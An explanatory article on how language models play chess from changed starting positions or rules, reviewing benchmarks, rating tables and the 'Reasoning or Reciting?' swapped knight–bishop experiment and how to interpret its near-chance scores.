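# How language models play chess when the starting position or the rules are changed

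## Chess variants and how a model's play is measured

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. A small part of that text consists of chess games, which players record move by move in a compact notation and publish by the million. General-purpose language models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which are trained on all kinds of text, can therefore play chess when a user asks for a move in a prompt. Researchers have also built chess-trained transformers, which are the same type of neural network but learn only from chess positions and moves and cannot read instructions.

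Either sort of network may find a good move by calculating its consequences or by reproducing what players usually do in such positions. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary chess, so experimenters change the starting position or the rules to make records of ordinary games less useful. They then measure how much worse the networks play.

### The rules that matter

White and Black move in turn on a board of 64 squares. The letters a to h name the columns, or files, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, or ranks, counted from White's side, so every square has a name such as e4. Each side begins with eight pawns in front of a back rank of rook, knight, bishop, queen, king, bishop, knight and rook, listed from the a-file to the h-file.

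The rook moves any distance along a rank or file, the bishop along a diagonal, and the queen in all of these directions. None of them can pass over another piece. The knight jumps in an L-shape, two squares one way and one to the side. The king moves one square. A pawn moves one square forward, or two on its first move, but captures diagonally. A piece captures by landing on an enemy piece's square and may not land on a square its own side occupies.

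A king under attack is in check, and a player who cannot get out of check has lost by checkmate. The Laws of Chess published by the international federation, FIDE (2022), forbid any move that leaves or places the player's own king in check, so a player in check must deal with it at once. A piece that alone shields its king from an enemy rook, bishop or queen is pinned, which means it may not leave the line of attack. Whether a knight move is legal can therefore depend on a bishop on the far side of the board.

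Castling is a single move in which the king goes two squares towards a rook and the rook goes to the square the king crossed. Neither piece may have moved before, the squares between them must be empty, and the king may not start on, cross or reach an attacked square. The first condition depends on earlier moves, which a picture of the board does not show.

Every standard chess game starts from the same position, so early moves recur across games, while later positions vary more. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, points out that at the highest level the first 15 to 20 moves often follow lines that players have analysed and stored in databases. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) generated 50 games by repeatedly picking among an engine's three best moves, then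 looked up each position in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. The database's coverage of these positions was high at first, fell rapidly, and was lowest around move 30. Opening positions also appear widely in books and forum discussions. Nobody outside the companies that build the large models knows exactly what was in the training data, but the models probably saw the common openings thousands of times.

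### Three kinds of change

The smallest change keeps every piece but shuffles the back rank. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, proposed this variant, now called Chess960 or Fischer Random, in 1996 to remove the advantage of memorised openings. The pawns start on their usual squares, and Black's pieces mirror White's. The bishops must start on opposite-coloured squares, and the king must start between the rooks.

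The number 960 comes from counting the ways to place each kind of piece in turn. The back rank has four light and four dark squares, so the bishops, one on each color, can stand in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. The queen can take any of the six remaining squares, and the two knights can then occupy two of the remaining five in 10 ways. The king must stand between the rooks, so there is only one way to fill the last three squares. The product is 16 × 6 × 10 × 1 = 960.

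Ordinary chess is one of these arrangements, number 518 in the usual list. Number 524 is the same except that the knights and bishops have swapped places. The king and rooks may start on unusual squares in Chess960, so its castling rule specifies that the king and rook finish on the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they began.

A new starting order can make the game harder as well as less familiar. Barthelemy estimated how hard it is to identify the best move over the first ten moves by each side. A move adds close to one bit to his total when the two best options are nearly equal, and almost nothing when one is clearly better. Ordinary chess scored 11.20 bits, while arrangement 524, the knight–bishop swap, scored 17.17, the highest of all 960, although he warns that a deeper engine search could change the ranking. A model that plays worse from a shuffled start is therefore not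 necessarily doing so because it lacks memorized play to draw on.

An experimenter can go further and create an unfamiliar position without changing the rules, for instance by playing random moves from the usual start or by scattering pieces over the board. A Chess960 game still begins with intact rows of pawns and may look like ordinary chess after some moves, but randomly scattered pieces lack that familiar structure. Bishops still move diagonally and kings must still escape check, so a player who knows the rules knows enough to find a legal move.

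Changing a rule, unlike changing the starting position, can leave the board looking ordinary. In atomic chess, for example, a capture also removes the capturing piece and all neighbouring pieces except pawns. Co and Konuganti chose this variant for *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* because it keeps the notation of ordinary chess but changes the legal moves and the ways to win. A model has to understand the new rule as well as apply it, so a careful experiment includes a comprehension check, a simple question that tests whether the model has understood the change. Without one, a bad move might only mean that the model missed the instruction.

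### How a position reaches a model

Most tests give the model only text. Here is a well-known position, the Ruy López opening with Black to move, in the usual forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Move list, standard notation | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5` |
| Move list, coordinate notation | `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5` |
| FEN | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3` |

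Standard notation gives a letter for the piece (N for knight, K for king, no letter for a pawn) and the square where it arrives. Coordinate notation gives the square it leaves and the square it reaches. When Black moves a pawn from a7 to a6, the move is `a6` in standard notation and `a7a6` in coordinate notation. Standard notation is shorter, but how a move is written can depend on where the other pieces are. If two knights can reach f3, `Nf3` is ambiguous and the writer must add the starting file or rank, as in `Ngf3`.

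FEN, short for Forsyth–Edwards Notation, describes the board directly, listing the ranks from the eighth to the first with slashes between them. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares, so `2n5` means two empty squares, a black knight and five empty squares. The next fields give the side to move (`b` for Black), the remaining castling rights, and information about en passant, a special pawn capture available for one move only. The last two fields give the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the current move.

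A move list records the same game, but the model has to reconstruct the board from it. Suppose Black continues with the pawn move `d6` and White castles. The pawn has left d7, so the knight on c6 is now the only piece between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king on e8. The knight is pinned, which makes `Nd4` illegal, although it was legal before the pawn moved. The list doesn't mark this change. To notice it, a model must combine a bishop move, a knight move and a pawn move with the fact that the king has never left its square. A FEN string gives the position directly, though the model must still count empty squares from the digits and trace the diagonal. In Chess960, a model given a move list also needs the starting position, because the same moves can lead to different positions from different starting orders.

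Tests differ in what they give the model and what they ask it to do. Pleiss and colleagues supplied a FEN string and asked for a single move in both notations. In the benchmark *LLM CHESS*, by their description, models play whole games and can request the current board and the list of legal moves. A model that picks from such a list doesn't have to work out which moves are legal, so its score is weaker evidence of whether it can apply the rules.

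### Legality, quality and strength

The legal-move rate is the share of a model's proposed moves that the rules allow in the given position. If a model answers in 50 positions and 43 of the answers are legal, its rate is 86%. Experimenters usually count an answer with no readable move as a failure too, so formatting errors can also lower the rate. Small error rates add up over a full game. If errors are independent, a model with a 98% rate has only about a 45% chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one.

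A model's share of legal moves also depends on how many attempts it gets. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, measured this share on checkmate puzzles and called it "sanity". RedPajama 3B, a small general-purpose model, scored 19.3% with one try per position and 50.8% when any of up to ten tries could count. Comparing one model's one-try score with another's ten-try score would therefore be misleading. Ten independent tries at the 19.3% rate would have given roughly 88%, which suggests that the model failed repeatedly on the same positions.

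Centipawn loss measures how much worse a move is than the best one. A chess engine, a program far stronger than any human, assigns each position a value in hundredths of a pawn, and the loss is the drop in value from the engine's best move to the move played. In the test by Pleiss and colleagues, the engine Stockfish preferred `Nf6` in the Ruy López position above. The popular `a6` lost 13 centipawns and the older `Nd4` lost 43, so a player who chose each of the three moves once would average about 19. As a rough guide, Pleiss and colleagues treat losses under 10 as equal to the best move and losses far above 100 as blunders. They also cap the loss at 1,000 so that one very bad move doesn't dominate the average.

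The weakness of this measure is that 300 centipawns can decide a game or mean very little. Lichess, a free chess server, converts an engine's evaluation *c*, in centipawns, into an estimated chance of winning:

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·*c*))

This is a simplified version of the server's published formula. Win% loss is the number of percentage points by which a move lowers the result. A player who slips from an equal position (0) to −300 falls from 50% to about 25%, a loss of 25 points. A player who slips from +1,000 to +700 also loses 300 centipawns, but falls only from 97.5% to 92.9%, a loss of under 5 points. Lichess fitted the curve to games between players rated around 2300, so it estimates such players' chances, which may not match a language model's. Pleiss and colleagues decided against this type of measure because it flattens out when one side has already won, and they still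 wanted to distinguish slightly inferior moves from terrible ones in those positions. That seems reasonable for randomly scattered pieces, where one side is often far ahead from the start. Win% loss is easier to interpret when comparing how much harm moves do to a game.

Neither measure has a natural value for a move that the rules forbid. Pleiss and colleagues assign it 1,000 centipawns, the same as losing by checkmate, on the ground that an illegal move loses at once. Under FIDE's standard rules the first one only gives the opponent two extra minutes, and the second loses the game. The figure is a convention, then, and a heavy one. On boards with randomly placed pieces GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning effort (a setting for how much text a model may generate for itself before it answers), gave a legal move in 35% of cases. Those legal moves lost 537.23 centipawns on average. The combined score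 is

0.35 × 537.23 + 0.65 × 1,000 = 838.03

and 650 of those 838 centipawns come from the penalty. A player that never broke a rule but threw away 838 centipawns on every move would get the same score, for quite different reasons. Dropping the illegal moves does not fully repair this, since the positions left over may be the ones where the model found the board easier to read. It is better to have the legal-move rate and the loss on legal moves side by side.

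An Elo rating summarises the results of whole games. The scale is arbitrary according to FIDE's rating rules (2023), so only differences between ratings are meaningful. Under those rules, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to average 0.76 points per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor K. If K is 20, the lower-rated player in this example gains 15.2 rating points for a win and drops 4.8 for a loss.

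Ratings from different pools of opponents are not directly comparable. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin, Crispino and colleagues (2025) reported a peak rating of 758 against an engine calibrated to chess.com. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) ties its ratings to the Lichess scale through 32 games per model against eight engines. It rates its own model, QUEEN, more than 600 points above the general-purpose model Sol, a gap it converts to an expected win rate of 97.4%. Those two ratings can be compared with each other, but not with the 758 from *LLM CHESS*. The method of calculating ratings also varies. Tang gives a rating of 1530 for ChessLLM, a language model with extra training on chess, and notes that this does not match its developers' own calculation, which updated the rating after every game using an undisclosed value of K, the factor that sets how far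 one game can move a rating.

### Recall and search

Recall means producing a move because it fits positions or patterns seen in training. It can be as narrow as remembering that `a6` is a standard reply in the Ruy López, or as broad as a habit of bringing knights towards the centre, which helps even in positions that no one has recorded. Search means choosing a move by working out what follows from several candidate moves and comparing the results. For example, a player might consider `a6`, ask where the bishop would go, look at the position after each retreat, and then do the same for `Nf6`. Knowing the rules is separate from both, since a program that picks legal moves at random never breaks a rule but plays terribly.

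A move alone seldom shows how it was chosen. In the Ruy López position, for example, GPT-4o and GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort chose `a6`, and so did the engine Leela Chess Zero, which had learned by playing against itself, without human games.

Players can also combine calculation with learned patterns, and strong players more or less have to. Barthelemy counts around 20 possible continuations per position in the early moves, so looking four half-moves ahead already means some 160,000 sequences. A player has to pick out the few worth following and judge the positions where the calculation stops, and learned patterns work well for both. Leela Chess Zero combines the two with a neural network that evaluates positions from patterns and a tree search that uses those evaluations to decide which lines to explore. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering could do something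 similar, taking familiar moves as candidates and checking them in the text it writes.

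## Standard chess and games from preset openings

How far a model falls when the game changes depends on how well it plays the ordinary game. In late 2026 the best general-purpose models play that at roughly the level of a strong club player. The most current figures come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a live public table that places models on the Lichess scale through games against each other and against engines whose ratings stay fixed. The engines include Maia-1900, a neural network that imitates human players (1816), and a program that moves at random (400). For each move, a model receives the position as FEN and as a text diagram, plus the earlier moves. It gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. These entries date from early December 2026:

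| Model (reasoning effort) | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | Oct 2026 | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
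| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | Aug 2025 | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | Aug 2025 | 201 | 112–289 | 214 | 91.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads, with an estimated FIDE rating of about 2130. But it has played only 13 games, and its interval overlaps heavily with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is nine months older. It is therefore too early to say that Gemini 4 Carbon plays better. GPT-6 Astra's rating is more certain because it is based on 61 games. Claude Fable 5.2 could be as strong as GPT-6 Astra or more than 300 points weaker. GPT-6.2 has no entry. Newer models do not always have higher ratings. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a rating of only 378 at high effort, compared with 1148 for GPT-5.4, released a month earlier.

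Reasoning effort matters at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 gains almost 900 rating points between its minimal and medium settings. Claude Opus 4.6 goes from a rating of 7 with no written reasoning to 1174 at medium effort, though these ratings are based on nine and five games respectively. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is an exception, with a higher rating than GPT-5 at medium effort even though it writes no reasoning before it moves. A model can evidently play decent ordinary chess without writing out a search, but one would expect this kind of strength to suffer in unfamiliar positions.

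Whole games contain many easy moves, but Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests only hard ones. It consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move that a simulated player missed. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, the top model found under 40% of these moves. Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 tried 20 positions each. The best two found 75%, and the other three between 40% and 50%, on a sample slightly harder than the full set. The model score is a year old and predates the top five models in the table above, so it probably understates what current models can do.

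### How the set-up changes the baseline

Published ratings for a single model can differ by more than 1,000 points. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, is rated 1334 in the Lichess-scale table, while *LLM CHESS* rated it 758 with low reasoning effort and *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) rated it 1948. Much of the difference comes from the scales, since a player that moves at random is rated 400 in the Lichess-scale table and 1524 in *ChessArena*. But o3's lead over the random player also differs, at 934 points in the Lichess-scale table and 424 in *ChessArena*. One reason is that *ChessArena*'s random player rose in the ranking by winning 91 games, 87 of them by forfeit because language models failed to supply a usable move.

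Forfeits also dominated the early results in *LLM CHESS* (December 2025). More than 50 models each played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. On average, models without special training for reasoning won 0.7% of their games and lost 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions. For reasoning models, these figures were 45.4% and 24.4%. Only o3 at medium effort won every game. GPT-4o never lost by failing to follow the instructions, but it drew 27 of its 30 games, which lasted on average almost to the 100-move limit.

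A few of the stronger models then played the engine Dragon 1 at several skill levels. o3's rating of 758 comes from these games and is slightly above the chess.com average. Saplin had already reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, in September 2025, that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. *ChessArena*, from the same month, covered 13 models and more than 800 games, and no model won a game against Maia-1100, which imitates amateur players. Maia-1100 is rated 1628 in the Lichess-scale table, and the leading models are now several hundred points above it.

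#### Unreadable answers and illegal moves

Liu and colleagues counted unreadable answers and illegal moves separately. These are their results for full games in which the models were given the current board but no list of legal moves. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the unreadable answers.

| Model | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal | Illegal, among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
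| o3 | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 9.2% | 52.3% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4% | 40.8% | 57.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 18.4% | 71.8% | 20.4% |

Of the four models, o3 gave the fewest legal answers, but it also broke the rules least often. Liu and colleagues attribute the unreadable answers to poor instruction-following. The limit of 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) on a reasoning model's answer may also have cut some of them short. In a separate test on 1,000 positions from *ChessArena* games, o3 gave a legal move 98.0% of the time, so ignorance of the rules was not its main problem. If an experiment counted illegal moves and unreadable answers together, researchers could mistake a longer, truncated answer in an unfamiliar position for a loss of chess knowledge.

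#### The list of legal moves

Liu and colleagues ran the 1,000 positions and 1,008 chess puzzles twice, once with a list of the legal moves in the prompt and once without. "Top three" in the table means the model chose one of the engine's three best moves. Each cell gives two results, the first with the list and the second without it.

| Model | Legal moves | Top three | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
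| o3 | 99.6% → 98.0% | 58.7% → 62.0% | 55.6% → 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% → 85.5% | 37.6% → 40.5% | 14.0% → 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% → 71.6% | 25.9% → 29.3% | 7.2% → 15.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.8% → 64.2% | 24.9% → 17.0% | 9.1% → 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% → 9.8% | 13.4% → 2.1% | 1.4% → 0.0% |

Giving a model the list of legal moves can hide that it barely knows how to play. With the list, Qwen3-8B, the smallest model here, chose a legal move 96.2% of the time, but a random choice from the list would always be legal. Random choices also matched a top-three move 14.8% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-8B did. Without the list, more than 90% of Qwen3-8B's moves were unusable.

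The stronger models made legal moves more often with the list, but the quality of their moves seems to have fallen. Without it, GPT-4.1 solved more than twice as many puzzles, and a larger share of its moves ranked in the top three, even though illegal moves counted as misses. Perhaps a model given a long list is more likely to choose a plausible move from it than to analyze the position.

*LLM CHESS* found a similar split in games against the random player, where a score of 50 means as many wins as losses. When the models could no longer request the legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell from 61.7 to 36.7 and o4-mini rose from 73.3 to 86.7, both at low effort. With 30 games per condition, o4-mini's gain could easily be due to chance. o4-mini scored 96.7 when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so part of its weakness in the standard set-up came from handling the requests for them.

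In full games, better individual moves don't make up for illegal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a *ChessArena* rating of 1819 when given a list of legal moves and 1616 without it. It lost two games with the list, both by checkmate, and twelve without it, eleven of them by forfeit. A rule change that makes legal moves harder to find would therefore hurt results mostly in tests without a list, and tests with one could show almost none of the effect.

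#### The record of the game

*ChessArena* also had a "blindfold" condition, in which the models saw the moves so far but no board. o3's legal-move rate dropped from 98.0% to 86.9%, and the rate for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, dropped from 90.7% to 43.6%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, stayed at about 72%. Liu and colleagues read the models' answers and found that the reasoning models tried to rebuild the board and often failed, while GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation.

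When GPT-4.1 was shown the board in standard chess, adding the earlier moves helped more in PGN, the usual file format for recorded games, than in coordinate notation. With no history and no list of legal moves, the model gave a legal move 68.4% of the time. Adding the history raised this to 70.2% in coordinate notation and 75.4% in PGN. PGN also raised the share of top-three moves from 28.4% to 34.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that PGN resembles the model's training text more closely. Both formats contained the same moves, so the extra gain from PGN probably came from familiarity.

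### Twenty popular openings

The mildest change is to choose the first moves for the players. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) did this with 11 models that were available in February. Every pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour, for 2,200 games in all. The models received the position as FEN and all the moves played so far, but no list of legal moves, and had to answer in standard notation. After an invalid answer, a model was told only that the move was invalid, and it lost the game after four failed attempts on the same turn.

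In ordinary games all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, in which Black answers `e4` with `c5`. A ranking based on these games might partly reflect how well each model plays the Sicilian. Each game in a second condition, Chess Opening, therefore began from one of the 20 most popular two-ply openings (White's first move and Black's reply) in the Lichess database. The models chose every move after that.

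| Model | Ordinary start | Preset openings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1253 | −72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1263 | −34 |
| o3 | 1009 | 934 | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 889 | −44 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 739 | −34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 635 | +3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 484 | −41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 252 | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 228 | +39 |
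| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 102 | −20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | – |

Only the two Gemini models change places, and they are within 30 points of each other in both conditions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads o3 by 316 points from the ordinary start and 319 from the preset openings, which in either case gives it an expected score of about 0.86 points per game. The largest change, o3's 75 points, is within the uncertainty, as the 95% intervals for the leading models extend roughly 100 points in each direction. The ranking evidently does not depend on the Sicilian. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* in April that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had since taken the lead in *Game Arena*'s public chess table, with 1415 points to Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 1314.

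Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest-rated model to zero in each condition, so the ratings measure only the differences between the 11 players. The minus signs in the table therefore do not mean that the models played worse from preset openings. If the preset openings had weakened all the players equally, the ratings would have stayed the same. An absolute decline in play would show up in games against a fixed engine or in the average loss per move in each condition.

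Stockfish also estimated each side's chance of winning throughout the games. In both conditions, the models were nearly equal in the opening, and the stronger ones gradually built up an advantage in the middlegame. This pattern would be expected if all the models know the same opening moves and differ in how well they play afterwards. Two players who calculated every move from the start could also produce much the same pattern, because they begin from a roughly equal position and small mistakes take time to add up.

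Invalid answers followed a similar pattern. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% came in the first half. The model was often in check and proposed a move that left its king under attack. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think that memorised openings partly explain the low early error rate. This is plausible, but checks and pins are also rarer at the start of a game, so a model that overlooks them would make fewer illegal moves there.

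*ChessArena* found the opposite trend, with illegal moves falling from 5.4% of answers in the first 40 moves to less than 2% after move 80. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because most of *ChessArena*'s entrants had the list of legal moves, and its first 40 moves include much of the middlegame as well as the opening. Models that often break the rules also tend to forfeit early, so the later moves come mostly from more reliable models.

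The main limitation of the preset openings is that they are all popular, so a model that has learned the Sicilian from game records has probably learned the others too. Two plies also restrict the game very little, and the next few moves usually lead to equally well-known positions. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes the models as relying on pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the moves they consider. Twenty popular openings cannot show how much the models rely on pattern recognition, because familiar patterns are useful in all of them. Testing this would require rare openings that are just as balanced, or positions that no game database contains.

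## Swapped knights and bishops: judging whether an opening is legal

Swapping the knights and bishops on the back rank takes a model further from familiar play than *Game Arena*'s popular openings did, because it makes many of the usual first moves illegal. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four models from early 2023 on this swap. Chess was one of 11 tasks in which they changed a usual condition and compared the results with those under the original condition. In arithmetic, for example, they asked for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. A model with a general method for adding should do about equally well in both, while one with habits specific to base 10 should do much worse in base 9.

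For chess, the models read an opening of four plies, two moves by each side, and answered only whether all the moves were legal. The prompt specified that the opening did not have to be good. Barthelemy estimates that good moves are unusually hard to find from the swapped start, but judging legality requires only the rules and the positions of the pieces.

### The openings and the comprehension check

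After the swap, White's bishops start on b1 and g1 and the knights on c1 and f1. Black's pieces mirror them, and every piece moves as usual. Suppose both sides begin with `1. e4 e5`, which is legal from either start. The knights can then go to these squares:

| Knight | Ordinary start | Swapped start |
|---|---|---|
| White, queen's side | b1 to a3, c3 | c1 to b3, d3, e2 |
| White, king's side | g1 to e2, f3, h3 | f1 to e3, g3 |
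| Black, queen's side | b8 to a6, c6 | c8 to b6, d6, e7 |
| Black, king's side | g8 to e7, f6, h6 | f8 to e6, g6 |

The opening `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6` is legal only from the ordinary start, where White's knight jumps from g1 to f3 and Black's from b8 to c6. After the knights and bishops are swapped, g1 and b8 hold bishops, and no white knight can reach f3 and no black knight can reach c6 on move two. The opening `1. e4 e5 2. Ng3 Ng6` is legal only after the swap, because it needs knights on f1 and f8. From the ordinary start, no white knight can reach g3 on move two, and no black knight can reach g6.

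For each setup, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate 400 such openings, 200 of them legal only from the ordinary start and 200 legal only from the swapped one. A model that gives the same answer every time, whether "yes" or "no", therefore scores 50%. The prompt described the swap in words and gave the opening in standard notation, without a diagram or a FEN string, so the model had to keep track of where the pieces were.

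The comprehension check was a separate question about where the knights and bishops start. The researchers asked about each of the eight pieces 15 times, for 120 answers per condition. They kept the randomness of the answers low, so the 15 answers about each piece were probably nearly identical, and the check is closer to eight questions than to 120. It also tests only whether a model can name the new squares, which is easier than using them to follow a sequence of moves.

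### The results

The researchers ran each test twice, once with a plain question and once with the phrase "Let's think step by step" added to prompt the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Step by step | Ordinary start | Swapped start | Check, ordinary | Check, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 73.8% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4 | yes | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
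| GPT-3.5 | no | 60.1% | 54.4% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 60.2% | 48.9% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | no | 59.2% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | yes | 60.2% | 50.4% | 76.7% | 100.0% |
| PaLM-2 | no | 48.0% | 51.5% | 61.7% | 23.3% |
| PaLM-2 | yes | 48.5% | 51.2% | 50.0% | 23.3% |

Swapping the knights and bishops lowered GPT-4's score by 34 points with step-by-step prompting and 24 without it. Both drops are far too large to be chance, and GPT-4 gave the right starting squares every time in the comprehension check, so it had evidently understood the instruction. Step-by-step prompting raised its score by 14 points from the ordinary starting position but by only 3.6 from the swapped one, and that smaller gain could easily be noise. If GPT-4 had been tracing each piece from its starting square, writing out its reasoning would probably have helped in both cases.

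The results for the other three models are much less informative. A model that guesses on 400 balanced questions scores 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. PaLM-2 stayed within that range throughout, so chance can explain its slightly higher scores after the swap. (Google had not released the largest PaLM-2, so this was the second-largest version.) GPT-3.5 and Claude scored about 60% from the ordinary start, four standard errors above chance, so they were doing better than guessing. After the swap they lost most or all of that ten-point margin, but it is hard to learn much from such a small drop.

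The comprehension checks further weaken the evidence. PaLM-2 named the right squares after the swap in only 23.3% of its answers, and Claude did so in half of its answers without step-by-step prompting. These models may have misjudged the openings because they misunderstood the new setup. With step-by-step prompting, Claude passed the check and still scored 50.4% on the openings, but it had not been much good at ordinary openings either, so in practice the chess result depends on GPT-4 alone.

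In most of their 11 tasks, Wu and colleagues found that the models that did best under the usual conditions also did best under the changed ones, which they take as a sign that some of the ability carries over. Chess is an exception. With step-by-step prompting, the four models' scores span 39 points from the ordinary start but less than 5 from the swapped start. GPT-4 was much better than PaLM-2 at judging ordinary openings, but it lost almost all of that advantage when the knights and bishops were swapped.

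### What a score of 53.6% can mean

GPT-4's 53.6% is about one and a half standard errors above chance. *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*, a July 2024 MIT News article on the research, fairly describes the chess score as no better than random guessing. But GPT-4 wasn't necessarily guessing, because a mixture of correct and systematically wrong judgements can also average out near 50%.

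Suppose first that the test openings were like the two above, legal from one starting position and illegal from the other. A model that ignored the swap would then give a wrong answer whenever its answer was right for the ordinary starting position. GPT-4 was right on 87.8% of ordinary openings, so it would have scored about 12% with the pieces swapped. It scored far more than that, so on this assumption it can't have ignored the swap throughout.

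The possible mixtures follow from some simple algebra. Let *c* be the share of openings that GPT-4 judged from the swapped start, as it should have, *n* the share it judged from the ordinary start, and *g* the share on which it guessed. Assume that it is 87.8% accurate whichever start it has in mind. Then

score = 0.878*c* + 0.122*n* + 0.5*g*

The three shares add up to 1, so this simplifies to

score = 0.5 + 0.378(*c* − *n*)

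A score of 0.536 gives *c* − *n* = 0.095. The result fixes the difference between the two shares and nothing else, so all of these mixtures fit it equally well:

| Judged from the swapped start | Judged from the ordinary start | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 30.0% | 20.5% | 49.5% |
| 54.8% | 45.2% | 0% |

GPT-4 might have understood about a tenth of the openings and guessed on the rest, or it might never have guessed but often judged openings from the ordinary starting position. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval for the score is 48.7% to 58.5%, so *c* − *n* could be anywhere from about −3 to +22 points. Without step-by-step prompting the score was 50.0%, which gives equal estimates for *c* and *n*, but both could be zero or both could be a half.

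#### A complication in the printed example

The only pair of test prompts that Wu and colleagues print suggests that an opening's text may be illegal from both starts, contrary to what the discussion above assumes. The opening for the ordinary start is `1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5`, and the one for the swapped start is `1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5`. Both describe the same movements, from f1 to e2 and from f8 to c5, but the letters differ because f1 and f8 hold knights after the swap. Bishops can make these moves but knights can't, so the opening is illegal after the swap, as intended. But the text `Nfe2 Nc5` is also illegal in ordinary chess, where there is no knight on the f-file and no black knight can reach c5.

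The odd-looking `f` in `Nfe2` supports the same conclusion. It is needed only if a second knight could reach e2, and on the swapped board the knight on c1 can do so once the pawn has left e2. A program that converted the move from f1 to e2 into notation for the swapped board would therefore write `Nfe2`.

If the program wrote all the openings this way, a model that ignored the swap would find nearly every one illegal and answer "no". It would be right about the half that really are illegal and wrong about most of the others, for a score of about 50%, not 12%. In the formula, judging from the ordinary start then earns the same 0.5 as guessing:

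score = 0.5 + 0.378*c*

The share judged correctly would be 9.5%, and GPT-4 could have ignored the swap in all the remaining openings. It could even have ignored the swap in every opening. In `1. e4 e5 2. Ne2 Ne7`, for example, the knights come from c1 and c8 after the swap, and those movements are legal only on the swapped board. A model that assumed the ordinary start would treat the knights as coming from g1 and g8, answer "yes", and be right by accident. About 14 such openings among the 400 would raise that model's accuracy from 50% to 53.6%.

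Two other scores fit this explanation. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 and Claude both scored exactly 50.0% after the swap, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer every time. A model that guessed at random would score exactly 200 out of 400 only about 4% of the time. Still, one printed example and two scores are weak evidence for how the whole test worked.

Scoring the legal and illegal openings separately would settle the question. Guessing should give around 50% on each. Answering "no" to everything gives 100% on the illegal openings and 0% on the legal ones. On openings whose text is legal from only one of the two starting positions, a model that ignored the swap should get about 12% on both the legal and illegal ones. Wu and colleagues report only the overall percentages, but they released the prompts and the models' answers, so the separate scores can be computed.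 Doing so might also explain why 53.6% does not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 400. Perhaps they left out some unreadable answers.

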